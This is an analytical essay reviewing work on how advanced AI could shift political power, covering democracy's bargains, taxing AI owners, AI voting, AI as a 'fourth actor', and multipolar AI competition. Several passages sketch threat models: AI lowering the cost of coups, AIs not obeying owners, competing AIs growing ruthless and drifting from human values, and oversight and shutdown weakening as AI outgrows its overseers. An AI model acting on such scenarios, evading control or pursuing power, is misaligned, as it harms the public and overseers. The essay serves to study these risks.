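Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw industrial capitalism holding down wages and concentrating wealth, and predicted a crisis. Marx projected these trends forward without allowing for how markets and voters would respond. In the liberal countries, wages eventually rose a great deal and governments built welfare states. A coal miner's descendants might also work in jobs that nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen, such as ultrasound technician.

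Much of that response happened because the economy needed workers. Employers competed for labour, unions could stop production, and governments that wanted mass armies had a reason to look after potential soldiers. The response also took a long time. British wages grew much more slowly than output per worker until about 1840.

If AI does most of the work, employers won't have to compete for workers, and strikes will be much less disruptive. The comparison with Marx is a useful warning against assuming that nobody will react to a harmful trend, but it is reassuring only if something else can give people the bargaining power that demand for their labour gave them.

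### The vote as a promise that is hard to break

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain between a rich elite and a poor majority. As Goldstein and Salib describe the model, the elite sets taxes, but the poor can sometimes threaten to revolt. During a crisis the elite would promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it will break the promise once the danger has passed, so they revolt anyway. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because taking it back requires either broad consent or a coup.

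Suppose, with invented figures, that a revolt is possible in one year out of five, and that the elite can pay each household at most $1,000 in such a year. If it pays only in those years, its promises are worth an average of $200 a year to each household. The poor will revolt if each household could expect $400 a year after a revolution, even after accounting for the destruction. Giving the poor the vote prevents this if it brings each household $500 every year, and the elite prefers that to losing everything. If revolt becomes impossible, the elite no longer has to offer even the $200.

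Even if citizens lost the ability to revolt, the elite would still have to carry out a coup to end an established democracy. But AI could reduce the number of people needed for one. It could also make a coup more tempting, since voters would want to tax the owners of AI heavily if those owners received most of the country's income.

Goldstein and Salib think it is hard to say whether the chance of revolution will fall. New technology may help states detect plots, but under the vulnerable world hypothesis ordinary citizens could get very destructive weapons, which might make rulers fear them more. However, Acemoglu and Robinson's bargain works only if satisfying the majority removes the threat. Higher pensions won't satisfy the rare person who wants to destroy a city, and a frightened ruler may spend the money on surveillance instead.

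They also consider rulers who use AI to make human resistance impossible. They answer that AI agents may have goals that conflict with the ruler's, and that poor agents might want taxes and transfers too. This would give the ruler someone to bargain with, but the bargain could leave people out. The argument also assumes that the ruler's AI isn't fully obedient, and AI companies are working hard to make their systems obedient.

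Finally, they argue that peaceful ways of settling disputes become more valuable as war becomes more destructive. That should make rulers more careful with one another, but it gives little protection to citizens who cannot fight back.

The commitment argument therefore explains why democracy might survive for a while after people lose their leverage. It gives no reason to expect anyone would restore the vote after a successful coup, so legislatures should strengthen protections against coups while rulers still need people.

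### Taxing the owners of AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that governments living on taxes from AI will have little reason to represent their citizens. Goldstein and Salib think this misuses the idea of a rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil money. The economist Hazem Beblawi applied the term to countries whose income comes mainly from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. In the Gulf states, the government also owns the oil, whereas a government that taxes privately owned AI depends on the owners to keep the AI running and pay the tax. If the government shares the proceeds widely, ordinary people can buy stakes in AI, so the government will depend on many citizens. Those citizens will also remain the economy's main customers, so companies will keep making what people want.

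Goldstein and Salib are relaxed even about one private company owning all the AI labour. They expect that voters could easily regulate the company heavily, or seize it and distribute its wealth. But a government that seized the company would own the source of its own revenue, as the Gulf states do. The company might also resist, as the East India Company did when it held off Parliament for decades with far fewer resources.

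People might keep some leverage as workers. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them well-paid jobs, because an AI that spends an hour on simple work can't spend it on something more valuable. A lawyer who types faster than anyone may still hire a typist for the same reason. Human wages would fall if AI ran out of valuable work, or if it competed with people for energy and other things they need to live.

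Good wages alone wouldn't give these workers the power that Welsh miners had in 1915. If they went on strike, AI could take over their jobs, and the ruler would lose only the work that AI would otherwise have done.

### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will need changes, perhaps radical ones. AIs with their own goals could take part in markets only if they had legal rights and duties and could be reliably told apart. Voting is a harder problem because a company could make a million AIs with the same opinions, whereas raising a child is expensive and parents can't choose how the child will vote. If each AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power would win elections.

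They would probably exclude AIs that only carry out a particular person's wishes, since that person can already vote. They are more open to votes for AIs with values of their own, under some combination of these safeguards:

- a cap on AIs' share of the total vote
- legal limits on how many new AIs anyone can make
- random variation in the political views of new AIs, or a requirement to give them basic liberal values

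Many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

A cap on AIs' share of the vote protects people less than it might seem. If AIs had 20 per cent of the vote and all voted the same way, their side would need just over 37.5 per cent of the human vote to win. Random variation among the AIs would help more, provided that the companies making them didn't control it. Somebody would also have to define basic liberal values and decide whether an AI's views were its own or its maker's, which could let them choose much of the electorate.

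### AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They don't claim that these systems are conscious. By their test, something is an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to adapt to what it does and can't easily bypass it. A program that freezes bank accounts may qualify, but a market doesn't, because it has no single source of decisions.

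They want each of the four to be able to restrain the others. Their examples involving AI include:

| Actor | How it can check AI | How AI can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Refusing to use it, organising against it at work | Manipulating choices, dividing people |
| The state | Laws, bans, nationalisation, kill switches | Moving faster than regulators, spreading misinformation |
| Enterprises | Owning it, controlling its training data, limiting its abilities | Automating decisions, manipulating prices, disrupting markets |

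The last column mostly lists harms. When a senate refuses to pass a president's bill, it may protect people outside the government as well as its own position. An AI system that spreads misinformation weakens the state without protecting anyone from the state's power.

Ownership is a more basic problem. Madison held that the members of each branch of government should depend as little as possible on the others for their appointment and pay. An AI company decides what its model learns, pays for the computers it runs on and can retrain or delete it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves describe AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative". A model that reliably does what its owner wants adds to the owner's power and can't check it. If the model doesn't reliably do what its owner wants, it may be independent, but nobody can count on it to use that independence to protect the public.

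Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that corporations also got their powers from someone else. The East India Company received its charter from the Crown and later used its position to resist Parliament. Organisations can also find it hard to remove an AI system once they have built their procedures around it. The paper cites a British system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud, and whose results were relied on by the staff who dealt with claimants.

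That was a serious loss of control, but the system had no position of its own to defend. In a clearer example from the paper, the British government cancelled exams in 2020 and used an algorithm to grade pupils instead. The algorithm marked down many pupils from disadvantaged schools, and ministers abandoned it within days of the protests. Calling such a system an actor might even help ministries or companies blame it for their own choices. The paper leaves open who should be liable when AI causes harm.

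A law that made AI refuse plainly unlawful orders could restrain an owner, but the independence would then come from the legislature and whoever checked the model.

Most of the paper's practical proposals don't need a fourth actor, because they restrain the people who use AI. Some spread decisions out. A local community could veto the use of an AI system in its area, and permission to let AI make decisions would expire unless renewed. Others are central, such as a ban on AI deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims, and an oversight body that can demand documents. Another proposal is publicly owned AI, which would give governments and citizens an alternative to what companies offer.

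These checks could all fail for the same reason. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would happen if people gave a superintelligent AI limited authority to govern. Holding it to account, contesting its decisions and shutting it down are normally separate protections, but all three depend on people understanding what the AI is doing, so they would weaken together as its abilities outgrew those of its overseers. Better tools could help the overseers keep up. Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Qureshi, supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI. The branches would gain less independence if they all rented the same model.

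### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

If AI systems became independent powers, they might at least keep one another in check. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) compares a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs have roughly equal power.

The outcome depends partly on how fast the leading AI improves. If its abilities double every *τ* months, and its closest rival follows the same path *T* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

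*2^(T/τ)*

With a six-month lead, this is 2 if each doubling takes six months, but 64 if it takes one month. Millidge was inclined to doubt that doubling would be very fast, partly because training a new model seemed to take three to six months. That estimate reflected how companies worked in January 2026, and Millidge accepts that AI might learn to improve itself without retraining from scratch.

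A leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several at once, so players of multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization* combine against whoever is winning. Millidge thinks European states did much the same in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and that AIs probably would too unless one gained a decisive lead early. A world with many AIs would also give people more chances to learn from mistakes. If one AI proved dangerous, the others could contain it, as long as attack wasn't much easier than defence.

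But competition could also change the AIs. Suppose two start with equal resources, and one reinvests everything and doubles in size each year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on helping people and so grows by 90 per cent. After about 45 years, the first will be ten times as large as the second. Millidge worries that AIs which started out well aligned would have to become more ruthless or lose to others that were already ruthless. They might also pick up new values from one another, and most random changes would take them further from human values.

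The AIs might balance one another for decades while all of them lost interest in people. A coalition against the strongest AI protects its members, and Millidge suggests that those members might eventually agree to divide the universe according to their relative power.

A government could remove the ruthless AI's advantage by taxing every AI at the same rate and spending the money on people. In the example, both would then grow by 90 per cent. But the government would have to be strong enough to collect the tax from the most powerful AI. Millidge also points out that many precautions against a dangerous AI taking over would stop a well-intentioned one from removing dangerous rivals, so divided power can't bring only benefits.

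### How many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should hold power after a rapid advance in AI, if the aim is to reach a nearly ideal future. The estimate is between 10,000 and 1 million, assuming these people differ as much as people picked at random.

The main reason for wanting so many is that exceptionally good people may be rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would spend most of their resources on the right moral aims, and another one in 10,000 is just as committed to aims that conflict with these. Everyone else wants a comfortable life and cares little about distant galaxies, so the two committed groups divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers. If *N* people picked at random hold power, the expected share that goes to the right aims is

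*½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)*

This is about 0.25 per cent with 25 people, 9 per cent with 1,000 and 43 per cent with 10,000. It never exceeds 50 per cent, so adding people beyond 10,000 makes little difference.

Larger groups can also pay for things that each member values only slightly. If each person values a dollar spent on a shared moral cause a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects, at least 1,000 people must contribute before the deal benefits everyone. Diversity may also improve judgement. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, while a few dozen powerful people with different views can argue as equals.

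A more varied group has more trouble coordinating, may fight, and is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy a great deal. In one of the models, if a single member could cause such destruction alone, adding people stops helping at about 10,000. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that anyone could do this alone.

These numbers come from very rough guesses, and the paper's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness. A million powerholders would still be only about one person in 8,000. The models also assume more variety than a real group would probably have. A hundred colleagues who seized power through an AI company would resemble one another far more than a hundred strangers would. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse dangers,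 such as rising wealth inequality.

Powerful people can have different values without dividing power among themselves. A million shareholders, for example, may disagree about nearly everything and still leave one board in charge of the company. A pluralist also wants people with unusual values to be able to own property, publish and refuse orders, even if those values turn out to be wrong.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

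MacAskill is less willing than Goldstein and Salib to rely on institutions that solve problems as they arise. His *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, introduces the idea of a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. A society that doesn't know where it should end up can still build up wealth and knowledge, reduce the risk of catastrophe and keep its options open, much as lost hikers can climb to higher ground and look around.

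The long reflection is one version of this. MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, proposed a stable period, possibly lasting centuries, in which humanity would be safe from disaster. People could debate what the best society would be before anyone did something irreversible, such as settling other stars.

Goldstein and Salib call both ideas faint-heartedly liberal, because they sound liberal but might need illiberal measures. MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a coup by a small, well-meaning group had a 20 per cent chance of reaching exactly half that value, while democracy was certain to reach 45 per cent of it. The coup would achieve only 10 per cent on average, but it would be the only way to reach a viatopia.

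Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection because of economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Unless someone stopped this growth, society would change beyond recognition while people were still discussing how it ought to change. Goldstein and Salib think liberal societies already reflect on their values through debate, elections and markets, and don't have to stop to do it.

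MacAskill's essay predates this criticism but contains a fairly good answer to its first part. A viatopia is a position worth reaching, but MacAskill doesn't tell people to maximise their chance of reaching it regardless of the consequences. Someone who compared expected values would choose democracy in the example. MacAskill also wants to preserve options and improve public debate, and a coup would endanger both. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have also considered institutions. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, had already argued for judging institutions partly by their very long-term effects.

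MacAskill's best argument is that solving the most urgent problem first may not work when many huge problems arrive together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that an early event could lock in the future and leave later generations unable to make it mostly great. Elections can't correct a mistake like that. For example, if one company's spacecraft had already claimed most of the galaxies within reach, voters on Earth couldn't recall them by changing their government.

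A narrower long reflection could let the economy grow and forbid only irreversible steps. This could be compatible with liberalism. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that liberals who value future people's freedom can accept some limits on present freedom, for example to slow climate change. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon and planets, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it without a world government. The treaty has been easy to keep because nobody has been able to settle on the Moon or planets. Enforcing a similar ban against a company with advanced AI would be much harder, so countries would do better to agree on one while several of them are still strong enough to hold the others to it.
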